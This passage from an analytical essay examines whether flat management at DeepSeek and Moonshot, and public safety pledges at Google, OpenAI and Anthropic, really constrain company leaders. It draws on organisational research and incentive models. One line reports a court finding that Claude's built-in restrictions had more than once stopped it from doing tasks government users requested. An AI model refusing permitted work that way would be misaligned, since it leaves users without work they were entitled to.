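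Employees had an interest in this decision, because a listing would make it much easier for them to sell their shares. If DeepSeek needed their agreement, someone had to ask them, and there was little time to do so. Neither account mentions the staff, but the sources may have known why the deal stopped without knowing who had a say in it. So we know that one man's annoyance was part of the cause, but not whether anyone tried to talk him out of it. Still, we would expect this in a company whose founder decides about money, and it would be surprising in one where he can't act without his colleagues.

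### Moonshot: everyone discusses, the founders decide

Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, also has no formal departments or job titles, but outsiders know more about how it makes decisions. Liu Mo (2026), an independent writer, spent 100 hours inside the company and wrote about the experience in the magazine *Renwu*. Moonshot let Liu Mo interview any willing employee and attend any meeting that didn't involve trade secrets, and it had no right to edit the article.

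One weekly meeting in December 2024 lasted until about four in the morning. Around 20 young employees reported on their work, and the whole group discussed all of it. The co-founders then made the final decisions, so this was consultation rather than consensus. One employee, who had revised her Chinese New Year marketing plan six times without satisfying the co-founders, cried in front of more than 30 colleagues.

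A month later, DeepSeek's sudden success led Moonshot to narrow its strategy. When Liu Mo asked employees what mattered most, almost all said the model. Their agreement may have produced the new strategy, or employees may have come to agree after the co-founders chose it. Interviews a year later can't show which, and no outsider knows what the co-founders said to each other.

Moonshot's engineers have real authority over some technical questions. During one training run, important parameters began to behave dangerously in the number format the team was using, so the team switched to a more precise format halfway through. The engineers had the knowledge to decide, and there was no time to refer the question upward. Employees can also challenge managers directly at the annual company meeting. In 2025, the recruiters asked what they should tell candidates who also had an offer from DeepSeek.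 Asking was a good way to raise an awkward subject, but it left the answer to management.

### Hidden elites

Moonshot's co-founders decide openly, but the American political scientist and activist Jo Freeman was more worried about groups in which nobody seems to decide. Her essay *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* began as a 1970 talk about the women's liberation movement, where many groups had rejected leaders and formal rules. She argued that any group that lasts for a while develops a structure, and that refusing to write it down only hides it.

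In her account, elites form mainly through friendship, usually without anyone planning it. Friends talk between meetings and listen to each other more closely than to anyone else, so they tend to arrive with their views partly formed. Other members don't know how the group really makes decisions, and the group can't remove the elite because nobody appointed it.

Moonshot has just over 300 employees, and Liu Mo reports that more than 100 of its hires in a single year came through referrals by friends or friends of friends. People there see the resulting trust as an advantage, and it probably is for those who have it, but someone who arrives without friends may find it harder to learn whom they need to convince.

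Freeman accepted that an unstructured group could work if it was small and fairly uniform, had a specific task, communicated constantly and didn't depend on specialized skills. She thought the natural limit was about five people, or 10 to 15 if they formed overlapping subgroups. DeepSeek has some of these features, including researchers of similar ages and overlapping teams, but it is far too large.

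Liang may have hinted at who belongs to DeepSeek's inner circle, if it has one. He told investors that if the most important and longest-serving employees stay, the others are unlikely to leave. Disagreement from these employees would harm him most. A founder who needed the consent of a dozen veterans would still be constrained, but that is a much narrower claim than that the company runs by consensus.

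The video game company Valve is a well-known test of Freeman's argument. Its handbook for new employees, leaked in 2012, said that nobody reported to anybody else and that even the company's president was not their manager. It told them to choose their own projects and move their wheeled desks wherever they wanted to work. Jeri Ellsworth, a hardware engineer, struggled to recruit people for her project, and Valve dismissed her in 2013. She later said that the company had "a hidden layer of powerful management structure" and compared it to high school, with its popular kids.

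Ellsworth had reason to resent Valve, which makes her account somewhat less reliable. But she was specific, and she granted that the handbook was partly true and that people in small groups did decide as peers. Valve also admitted in the handbook that it was bad at mentoring and at spreading information internally, two of the conditions under which Freeman would expect insiders to gain an advantage.

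Holacracy is meant to prevent hidden elites by putting the structure in writing. Under this system, which the software entrepreneur Brian Robertson developed, a chief executive signs a constitution that transfers authority from managers to defined roles. A team member can block a change to those roles by arguing that it would cause harm. The person running the meeting may check that she has given a reasoned argument, but not whether the argument is right. The rules therefore specify how a dissenter can block a proposal, which Liang's account does not. However, whoever adopted the constitution can repeal it, so the staff keep their authority only as long as that person allows it.

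Tony Hsieh, chief executive of the online shoe retailer Zappos, kept enough power to abolish its managers without a consensus. He began introducing holacracy in 2013, and in 2015 he told employees to accept it or leave with severance pay. About 14% took the offer within a couple of months, and the figure later reached 18%, though some of them probably just wanted the money. Support among the remaining staff presumably rose because some opponents had left. The same could happen at any company that hires for shared enthusiasm and loses its sceptics, and its leaders could then sincerely report that everyone agrees.

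Zappos later moved away from parts of the system. The publishing platform Medium dropped it in 2016, and Andy Doyle, an executive there, said it had made large projects hard to coordinate. Liang's complaint that many things could not move forward sounds similar, although DeepSeek never adopted such elaborate rules.

Cathy Levine defended flat organization against Freeman in *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (1979). She argued that small groups built on friendship were a strength of the women's movement and that large formal organizations would reproduce the kind of power it opposed. She had a point, since companies with organization charts also have cliques and favorites. Freeman showed that removing formal ranks doesn't remove power, but not that restoring them would make it fairer.

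Ethan Bernstein and colleagues argued in *Beyond the Holacracy Hype* (2016) that self-management helps where work has to adapt quickly but is less useful where work has to be reliable, so most companies should adopt only parts of it. Liang's plan to mix strict and loose departments is close to this.

Some flat companies also have a clear procedure for settling disagreements. At Morning Star, a Californian tomato processor without managers, two colleagues in a dispute first go to a mediator. If that fails, a panel of colleagues hears the case, and as a last resort the president makes a binding decision, as the management writer Gary Hamel reported in 2011. The president therefore has the final say, but everyone knows when he may use it, and he has to hear both sides first.

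### What would settle the question at DeepSeek

The evidence suggests that whether DeepSeek runs by consensus depends on the subject. Researchers probably have real authority over exploratory work that needs few chips. On large projects and releases, Liang most likely consults his colleagues and then decides, though he may so rarely push for something they dislike that neither he nor they notice the difference between this and consensus. On funding, it seems at least 85% likely that he could have gone ahead with it or stopped it whatever the staff thought. That figure is a judgment based on a few press reports and his own statements, and a single good document could change it.

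The most useful document would be a dated record of DeepSeek's largest proposals from the past two years, including training runs, model releases, price changes and both funding rounds. It would show what Liang initially wanted in each case, who objected, and what the company did. Meeting notes and the company's group chats may already contain much of this. The proposals to read first are those that stalled before Liang began creating departments, because he says there were many. If the staff refused something important that he still wanted, and he dropped it for good, his claim would be largely right, at least for decisions of that kind. If a major project went ahead although most of the researchers who had to work on it openly objected, he was consulting them and then deciding for himself.

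## Testing the claim that a shared vision binds the leadership

A shared vision can guide staff, who need fewer orders because they already know roughly what the company wants. It can also limit leaders by ruling out things they would otherwise do. Executives who say that a vision runs their company usually point to employees who work hard and agree about the goal. That is little evidence that the vision limits the leaders, and it may even mean that they have more control.

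### How shared values control staff

The sociologist Gideon Kunda spent about a year in the 1980s observing engineers at a large American technology company, which he called Tech in *Engineering Culture* (1992). Tech's managers gave few direct orders. Instead, they promoted a culture through speeches, workshops and slogans such as "Do what's right". Kunda called this normative control, meaning that the company tried to shape what employees thought and felt so that they would want to do what it needed. Nobody ordered the engineers to work very long hours, but many did, and some burned out. Employees often joked about the slogans but still acted on them.

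James Barker found something similar in *Tightening the Iron Cage* (1993), a study of ISE Communications, a small circuit-board manufacturer that had replaced its supervisors with self-managing teams. Managers supplied a vision statement, and the teams worked out what its values required. At first they agreed in general terms that everyone should be committed and punctual. Over time they turned this into rules, and one team decided that a member who came in late a third time and wouldn't change would lose his job. A worker told Barker that he used to be able to chat when the boss was away, but now "the whole team is observing what I'm doing". Barker concluded that the shared values controlled workers more tightly than the supervisors had, and that the control was harder to resist because the workers had helped create it.

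The rules at ISE applied to team members, not to the executives who had supplied the vision. These studies cover only two companies from decades ago, so we can't infer from them how often this happens, but they show that strong shared values can coexist with unconstrained leaders. If DeepSeek's researchers work late without being asked, that isn't evidence that the vision limits Liang, since we would expect the same if it didn't.

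Tech's later history gives a hint about whether its culture bound its leaders. Readers have widely identified Tech as Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker that had long avoided layoffs and whose staff saw job security as part of its culture. As its business declined in the early 1990s, the company began to lay off thousands of people. The tradition may have constrained the leaders for a time by delaying the layoffs, but it did not prevent them once they mattered enough to the company.

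### What would make a vision bind the people at the top

A vision is more likely to bind leaders if it is written down. Otherwise it is hard to show that a leader has departed from it, especially if colleagues understand it a little differently, as Liang says is true of DeepSeek's unwritten vision.

A written vision binds a leader much less if the leader also decides what it means. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The promise is public, but it takes effect only when the company's leaders change their minds, and by then they would presumably want to stop anyway. It would constrain them more if an outside panel could decide whether the condition for stopping had been met.

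Someone must also be able to impose consequences for a breach. This could be a court, a board or a customer with a contract, but in AI companies it may well be the staff. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. If he is right, dropping such a practice would disappoint the people who came for it, and some might leave.

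This kind of enforcement depends on who works at the company, which can change. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company where "IPO hopefuls" now work alongside effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and helped create Anthropic. Employees who joined for the stock are less likely to resign over a safety pledge than those who joined because of it.

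### Who can sue over a public purpose

A public benefit corporation seems to meet several of these conditions. Its charter states its purpose, and a judge can interpret it. But only shareholders can sue to enforce that purpose, not the users or future generations it is supposed to benefit.

The ownership threshold for such a suit is far lower once a company has listed its shares. At a private company worth $500 billion, shareholders would need a 2% stake, worth $10 billion, but at a listed company of that size they need only $2 million in shares. That is about 20,000 Anthropic shares at $98.85, the price they reached in early trading on 30 November. Going public therefore made it far easier to sue Anthropic's directors in this way, and a wealthy critic could now do so alone.

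A lawsuit over how Anthropic's directors balance their duties remains very hard to win. The legal test is lenient, and the company's stated purpose, to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, is broad enough that a director could sincerely defend either signing or refusing a military contract. Under Delaware law, disinterested directors are also unlikely to have to pay damages for getting the balance wrong, so a successful plaintiff could mostly hope for a court order changing the decision.

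Shareholders have hardly ever sued to enforce the public purpose of a public benefit corporation. Delaware created the form in 2013, and no well-known case has forced a board to give that purpose more weight. The lack of cases is only weak evidence that the duty doesn't constrain directors, since they might be obeying it for fear of a suit. But a small chance of being sued, and a smaller chance of losing, would probably not deter an executive who badly wanted to act against the purpose. Shareholders can also remove the purpose by an ordinary majority of the votes, which Delaware has allowed since 2020 if the board proposes the change and the charter doesn't set a higher bar.

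Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggests that public benefit status could lead some investors to discount Anthropic's stock. They may be right to do so even if nobody can enforce the company's public benefit purpose, because the law lets directors give up profit for it.

### Google's pledge on weapons

Promises that a company has already had reason to break are better evidence of whether a shared vision binds its leaders than its legal form is. Google's best-known promise of this kind grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google's executives wanted the contract, and the company joined the program in 2017. When employees found out, about 4,000 of them signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract, citing the company's old motto, "Don't be evil". About a dozen employees resigned.

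In June 2018 Google told staff it would not renew the contract. Days later, Pichai published a set of AI principles that listed uses the company would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms.

This is good evidence of a constraint on Google's executives. They had signed the contract, so we know they wanted it before the protest, and they gave it up after staff objected. The signatories were only about 5% of the workforce, but they included people whom rival companies would gladly have hired. The vision helped the protesters by giving them words their leaders had already endorsed. The defeat was limited, though, as Pichai said at the time that Google would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

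The constraint lasted less than seven years. In February 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced new principles without the list of forbidden uses. They cited global competition and argued that democracies should lead in AI. Management had written both the original pledge and its replacement. Parul Koul, the president of the Alphabet Workers Union, complained to *WIRED* that Google had dropped its commitment without input from employees or the public.

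The objections did not bring the pledge back. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google a contract worth up to $200 million, and that December it began offering Google's Gemini models to its staff. The old principles might have allowed some of this work, so we can't be sure how much dropping the pledge mattered. But Google's employees had clearly lost influence. In 2023 Google's parent company had announced 12,000 job cuts, and in 2024 Google had fired about 50 people over protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The pledge's wording was the same in 2018 and 2024, so the constraint most likely came mainly from employees' willingness and ability to resist, and weakened as those declined.

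### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

OpenAI didn't explain how it would count the 20% of computing power it promised, although a number sounds harder to evade than a vision. The promise could have meant 20% of the chips each year or a total to use up over four years. The base was also fixed in 2023, so if OpenAI's computing power later quadrupled, the promised amount would be only 5% of the new total.

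No one formally changed the promise. Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and that the team never came close to receiving 20%. Executives already controlled the allocation, so they did not need to amend the promise or win a vote. This gap between the formal promise and the actual allocation is an example of decoupling, and outsiders would probably not have learned of it if the people affected had stayed.

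Sutskever and Leike both left that month. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up the team and moved its work to other groups. The promise was in writing and specified a number, and two prominent leaders had strong reasons to insist on it, but even their departure did not make OpenAI keep it.

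Resignations put more pressure on a company if the people leaving can explain why. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and that those who refused risked losing their vested equity. Sam Altman apologized, and the company dropped the practice. Until then, some employees who left over a broken promise would have had to choose between saying so and keeping much of their wealth.

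### Anthropic's revisions to its safety policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a more formal process for changes. The company first published the policy in September 2023 and has revised it several times. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's trust. The executives therefore can't change the policy on their own, although Anthropic (2026) still calls it "a voluntary framework".

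In the early versions of the policy, Anthropic promised to pause if a model reached a certain level of capability before the matching safeguards were ready. The company removed this promise in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Semafor describes the change as replacing a binary trigger with more flexible responses. PC Gamer quotes Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer and a co-founder, who told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in the new policy that if careful developers paused while others went on, the least careful would set the pace.

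That argument could well be correct, and Kaplan may have believed it for a long time. But if a company can drop a promise once its leaders conclude that keeping it would be a mistake, the promise doesn't bind them when it would matter most. Competition was also foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw an early draft of the new version and warned in *Time* that without clear triggers, danger could build up gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

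The company issued four more versions by 8 July. It publishes a marked-up copy with each one, which makes changes easy to find and is much better than Google's or OpenAI's practice. One of the changes concerned the threshold for AI that automates AI research, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The new threshold isn't necessarily weaker, but it matters that the company can change a threshold it is measured against.

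Anthropic has also kept some of its commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a goal from February to build a system that could find ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding such flaws. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic reported finishing on 6 October 2026. Unlike OpenAI's 20% commitment, this goal had a date and a test, although Anthropic judged the result itself. Meeting the goal would be evidence of a constraint only if the executives had wanted to abandon it and found that they couldn't.

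### The threshold Anthropic said it had met

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the policy requires the pace of AI progress to double. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to bring still faster progress. The doubling can be observed or expected, and Anthropic relied on what it expected from future models.

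Under the policy, Anthropic plans at this point to record critical AI development activity, use AI to look for security threats and for misconduct by people or models, and systematically check whether its models behave as intended. It also plans to report on its progress, with outside review. These plans don't require the company to stop or slow down. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

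We can't conclude that the 2023 policy would have forced a pause in November, because its thresholds were different and the safeguards might have been ready. But the executives removed the promise to stop less than nine months before they declared that their research had reached a level dangerous enough to need special measures, so no one could see whether they would have kept it.

Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The decision appeared in a document for investors, ten days before the share sale closed. A company that leaves important facts out of a prospectus risks lawsuits, so the disclosure may have been due more to securities law than to the safety policy. The filing does not specify the future models or how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, so outsiders cannot easily check the judgment.

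Anthropic did more than the policy required. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. During the delay, it moved people to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. It will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to help build better ones, although Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days.

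Critics considered the training delay far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, points out that Amodei called it an experiment and a "first small step", and argues that it would hardly slow a runaway process. Amodei described the delay as proactive and promised to extend it if he and his colleagues were not satisfied by January, so the executives chose the delay and still decide when it ends.

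The 14-day rule may be a useful test, because it is specific and Anthropic will probably be tempted to break it. Suppose a competitor releases a much stronger model three days into one of the waits. If Anthropic still waits until the 14th day, the rule has some force, at least against a temptation of that size. If the company shortens the wait or decides that the new model doesn't count as "frontier", it followed the rule only while it had little to lose by waiting.

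### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the most expensive test so far of an AI company's stated values. Anthropic had gradually loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still barred them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave him until the 27th to accept the language. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days. The label also stopped contractors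 from using Claude on defense work.

A&O Shearman explains that Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two different laws. The courts reached opposite results.

Judge Rita Lin ruled in California on 27 August that the measures before her were "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that the victory was narrow. Lin's order allowed the Pentagon to reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier, but not to punish the company by cutting it off from unrelated business.

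In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk. The judges noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested, and that the two sides had disputed whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation abroad. They rejected Anthropic's free speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term rather than the company's support for AI regulation. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would likely grant one.

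These rulings determine what the government may do to Anthropic. Neither court had to decide this section's question, which is whether anything inside the company obliged its executives to refuse.

The refusal was costly. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Washington court accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" when it declined to suspend the label in April. The court also called the financial risk "relatively contained", according to MeriTalk. Anthropic's finance chief had told a court that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The publicity helped make Claude the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, but the executives could not have counted on that when they refused. A company that cared only about revenue would probably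 have signed.

We can compare three explanations of the refusal. The numbers are again invented, and the three start out equally likely.

| Explanation | Chance of refusing if it is true | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The executives wanted to accept, but something stopped them | 0.9 | 33% | 47% |
| The executives wanted the limits and were free to drop them | 0.9 | 33% | 47% |
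| The executives didn't care about the limits and were free to drop them | 0.1 | 33% | 5% |

The refusal makes insincerity much less likely, but it does not show whether Amodei was constrained or sincerely preferred to refuse, because a refusal was equally likely either way. He seems to have been doing what he already thought right, since in January 2026, before the ultimatum, he had published a long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that warned about autonomous weapons and AI surveillance.

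The timing also suggests that the leaders acted on sincere belief, not because a shared vision bound them. Anthropic published version 3.0 of its safety policy on the same day that Amodei met Hegseth. Within one week, the company dropped a promise that its leaders had come to consider unwise and kept, at great expense, limits that they still believed in. The executives got what they wanted in both decisions. If a shared vision had bound them, we might have expected it to protect the promise as well as the limits.

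Amodei may also have been both sincere and constrained by his employees. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits, and support among Anthropic's own employees was presumably at least as strong. If Amodei had wanted to give up the limits, he might have decided against it for fear of mass resignations. As far as we know, he did not want to, so we can't tell whether that fear would have stopped him.

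To show that a shared vision constrains the leadership, we would need evidence that someone with the power to sign wanted to sign and couldn't. The best place to look is the records from 24 to 26 February, which might include a draft acceptance that the directors rejected, or a message in which a senior executive argued for Hegseth's terms and gave up because the researchers would not accept them. If no such record exists, a change of leadership could provide the evidence later. If a new chief executive who had campaigned for the Pentagon's business tried to remove the two limits and failed, that would show that they bind whoever runs the company. Removing them in her first month would show that they had depended on Amodei.

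## Testing the claim that doing without performance metrics frees staff

A performance metric lets a boss control people from a distance. A chief executive who tells 50 sales teams to bring in 10% more revenue can use their sales figures to decide whom to reward, without sitting in their meetings or knowing their customers. But a metric also gives staff a standard to appeal to. A saleswoman who hits her target can demand her bonus from a manager who dislikes her, and he must either pay it or openly break the company's rule.

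A company that drops its targets loses both effects. Someone still has to decide who gets higher pay, more computing power or a promotion, and without a number that person relies on their own judgment. Liang says that nobody at DeepSeek has KPIs, but we can't tell whether this makes the staff freer until we know who makes these decisions.

### Why a company may be better off without targets

Targets can do harm by drawing effort away from work that nobody can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, illustrate this with teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. Critics of such schemes feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

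Suppose a researcher divides her week between raising benchmark scores, which her boss can measure, and looking for new methods, which he can't. The company needs both, so let the value of her week be the product of the hours she spends on each. She likes her job and, without a bonus, will work 40 hours and divide them however her boss asks. A bonus for benchmark scores makes her work longer, but she takes two hours away from new methods for every three she adds to benchmarks.

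| Bonus for benchmark scores | Hours on benchmarks | Hours on new methods | Value of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| Small | 26 | 16 | 416 |
| Large | 35 | 10 | 350 |
| Very large | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Only the small bonus helps, and that gain doesn't include the cost of paying it. A boss who looked only at the KPI would conclude that the largest bonus worked best, because the employee's benchmark hours rise in every row.

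Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus rate, slightly rewritten, is

(M − kU)/(1 + R)

where M is the value of another hour on the measured task, U is the value of another hour on the unmeasured one, and k is the number of unmeasured hours lost for each measured hour gained. R is larger if the measure is noisy or the worker dislikes an uncertain income. In the first row of the table, M and U are both 20 and k is two-thirds, so some bonus is worth paying. If she gave up a full hour of new methods for every hour she added to benchmarks, k would be 1 and the best bonus would be zero.

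Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for a case in which the unmeasured task is essential and the worker doesn't care how she divides her time. Any reward for the measured task then draws all her effort to it, so the company should pay a fixed wage. A fixed wage works only if people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, which seems true of the researchers DeepSeek hires.

They also argue that restrictions can substitute for incentives. An employer can let a salesperson on commission run personal errands during working hours because the commission gives her a reason to return to selling, but has more reason to restrict a bureaucrat on a fixed wage. We might therefore expect a company without targets to have firmer rules about what its staff may work on. Liang's refusal to pursue video generation, even though he considers it a good business, fits this prediction.

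The best-known evidence that looser evaluation helps research comes from biology. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) studied scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American foundation. At the time, the institute appointed scientists for renewable five-year terms, tolerated early failure and let them change direction. Grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder, were typically shorter, paid for a project described in advance, and were hard to renew if the project failed.

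The study compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes but not an appointment. The researchers weighted the second group to resemble the first, then compared how each group's output changed over time. The appointments raised the number of papers by an estimated 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. The appointed scientists also published 35% more papers that drew fewer citations than their own least-cited earlier work, after adjusting for the papers' age. We would expect people taking greater risks to produce more of both highly cited and little-cited papers.

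The institute also gives its scientists generous funding and prestige, so patience may not explain the whole effect. It may also have picked people who were about to do well anyway, which weighting can't fully rule out. More important for DeepSeek, outside experts still reviewed the scientists' work when their terms ended, and most of the scientists held university posts that the institute couldn't take away. The study supports slow evaluation by people who can recognize good research, but it doesn't show what happens when the boss is the only evaluator.

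Both lines of research give a chief executive selfish reasons to drop targets. KPIs may get in his way if he wants breakthroughs, so a chief executive who can do as he likes is about as likely to go without them as one whose staff constrain him.

### The judgment that replaces a target

Measuring performance can also give staff more control. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss who can pay a subordinate for results has less reason to check his choices, so he decides more often. But if the bonus is worth more to him than the pleasure of pursuing his own favorite project, he will propose her favorite instead.

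Without targets, bosses who want to know how people are doing have to observe them directly. Liang, who attends every team's meetings, may have little use for KPIs, which are most helpful to bosses who don't attend meetings.

Judging people in person also makes it easier to play favorites. Prendergast and Topel (1996), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, model a supervisor who reports on a worker's performance and cares, for personal reasons, how much that worker earns. The company has some information of its own and penalizes the supervisor when his report differs from it. His report then contains a bias of

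s × f/p

where s is how much the report affects the worker's pay, f is how much he likes the worker (negative if he dislikes her), and p is the severity of the penalty. If the stakes double, so does the bias. The harm goes beyond unfair pay, because a company that relies on biased reports also puts people in the wrong jobs.

A KPI can provide the independent information needed for the penalty. If a supervisor calls someone his best engineer but her figures are the worst on the team, his own boss can ask why. Prendergast and Topel find that companies worried about favoritism will tie pay less closely to supervisors' opinions and give more weight to factors supervisors can't distort, such as seniority. Such rules ignore some information about who is good, but they limit what a supervisor can do to people he dislikes.

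They also assume that supervisors enjoy having power over other people's pay. A company may therefore tolerate some favoritism as a perk for supervisors, like a larger office.

Unlike the supervisor in the model, Liang has nobody above him who can compare his judgments with other information or penalize him. But he owns most of DeepSeek, so he bears most of the loss if he promotes a mediocre friend. This gives him a better reason to judge fairly than most middle managers have. Still, the restraint comes from his own interest, and an employee he misjudged would have nowhere to appeal.

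Employees may respond by telling the boss what he wants to hear. In *Ingratiation and Favoritism in Organizations*, Rusinowska and Vergopoulos model workers who adjust the opinions they express to match their manager's. If DeepSeek's researchers think their options depend on Liang's opinion of them, their agreement with him is weaker evidence of consensus.

### Strict rankings at Meta

Meta ranks its staff much more formally. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg told employees that he would "raise the bar on performance management", and the following month the company dismissed about 5% of its workforce as low performers. That May, *Business Insider* reported that Meta had told managers of teams of 150 or more to put 15–20% of their people in the lowest performance category, compared with 12–15% a year earlier.

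The quota lets Zuckerberg control ratings from a distance, without needing to know the names of the people affected. It takes discretion away from middle managers but not from him. A manager who thinks all 150 members of her team are doing well still has to place at least 23 of them in the bottom category.

The ratings did give staff evidence they could use to dispute a decision. *Business Insider* reported that some of the people Meta dismissed in February had received good ratings at their previous review. They could show that the company had contradicted itself, which embarrassed Meta but generally didn't get them their jobs back. A DeepSeek researcher who thought Liang had undervalued her would have no such rating to cite.

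Meta's ratings are largely managers' opinions, so the comparison doesn't test Aghion and Tirole's result about objective measurement. It does show that a chief executive can dominate a company with strict reviews or with none. Most researchers would probably still prefer DeepSeek's arrangement, at least while its chief executive favors them.

### The unassigned half of the week

Several reports suggest that DeepSeek's staff have unusual freedom in their daily work. *DeepSeek Before V4* describes a company where nobody clocks in, most people leave between 6 and 7 p.m., and there are no explicit performance reviews or deadlines. *DeepSeek无人创业* (2026), a November article from the Chinese venture capital news site PEdaily, gives a similar account. The two may share sources, so we shouldn't count them as fully independent. But if they were badly wrong, we would expect some former employee to have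 contradicted them publicly.

Liang's reasons for these habits concern results. Royle quotes him as saying, "if you push too hard, you can't do research." Another reason is that DeepSeek attempts few things, so there is less to do. PEdaily adds that he thinks tired people make poor decisions that waste computing power. These are sensible reasons for a founder to leave his staff alone, but they don't oblige him to do so.

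Liang's limit on assigned work is also only a preference. In *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文*, he says it is "best" if such work takes no more than half of an employee's time, but he mentions no rule enforcing this. Whoever decides what counts as assigned work therefore also decides how much time remains. The weeks before a major release would be a good test, because if researchers' own projects stop whenever the company is busy, they have free time only when Liang can spare it.

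Chips impose a tighter limit. Liang says that people don't need to coordinate with anyone if their project uses little computing power, or if the company has enough to support it. In May he said DeepSeek had the equivalent of roughly 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, or about 74 for each of the 270 research and engineering staff it had that spring. A researcher who wanted 2,000 chips would need the shares of 26 colleagues as well as her own, so somebody would have to approve her request.

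No public account identifies who approves large requests. Since resources for promising ideas are allocated from the top down and Liang has no deputy, he presumably decides unless he has delegated the task. A KPI wouldn't necessarily help a researcher whose request he refused, but a published rule might, such as one guaranteeing a set number of chips to anyone whose last project met an agreed standard.

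### Who gets the options

The 2026 funding rounds made Liang's judgment of his staff worth far more to them. Yicai's *China's DeepSeek to at Least Double Workforce in Race to AGI* reported a valuation of 400 billion yuan in June, and by November PEdaily put it at more than 500 billion. At that valuation, options over 0.01% of the company would be worth about 50 million yuan, or $7 million, before subtracting the exercise price. The s in Prendergast and Topel's formula is therefore very large.

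PEdaily reports that important and long-serving employees received large grants. Anyone can check how long a colleague has worked at DeepSeek, so a grant based on seniority would leave Liang little room for favoritism. Importance is a matter of opinion, and because the company has no formal reviews, Liang probably decides who is important.

Outsiders can't see how much weight each criterion gets. Chinese companies often hold employees' shares through a partnership that appears in the public register, but PEdaily found no clear sign of one at DeepSeek. We also don't know whether a committee sets individual grants, or whether Yan Wentao, who joined as chief financial officer in September, has any say in them. Liang has a majority of the votes, so other shareholders couldn't force him to adopt a different plan. Once he has granted options, however, a contract may protect them. Its terms matter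 because employees depend on him much more if he can cancel their options than if they already own them.

### Why fewer people seem to be leaving

Departures could indicate whether researchers value their freedom. DeepSeek lost several well-known people before its first funding round. Luo Fuli, who had worked on its V2 model, joined Xiaomi in November 2025, and Wang Bingxuan, a core author of its first language model, moved to Tencent around the end of that year. Ruan Chong, who had worked on models that handle images, joined the autonomous driving company DeepRoute in January 2026. Guo Daya went to ByteDance in April. PEdaily says news of departures has been rare since the funding.

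DeepSeek's relaxed management can't by itself explain why departures fell, because the company already had no KPIs when these people left.

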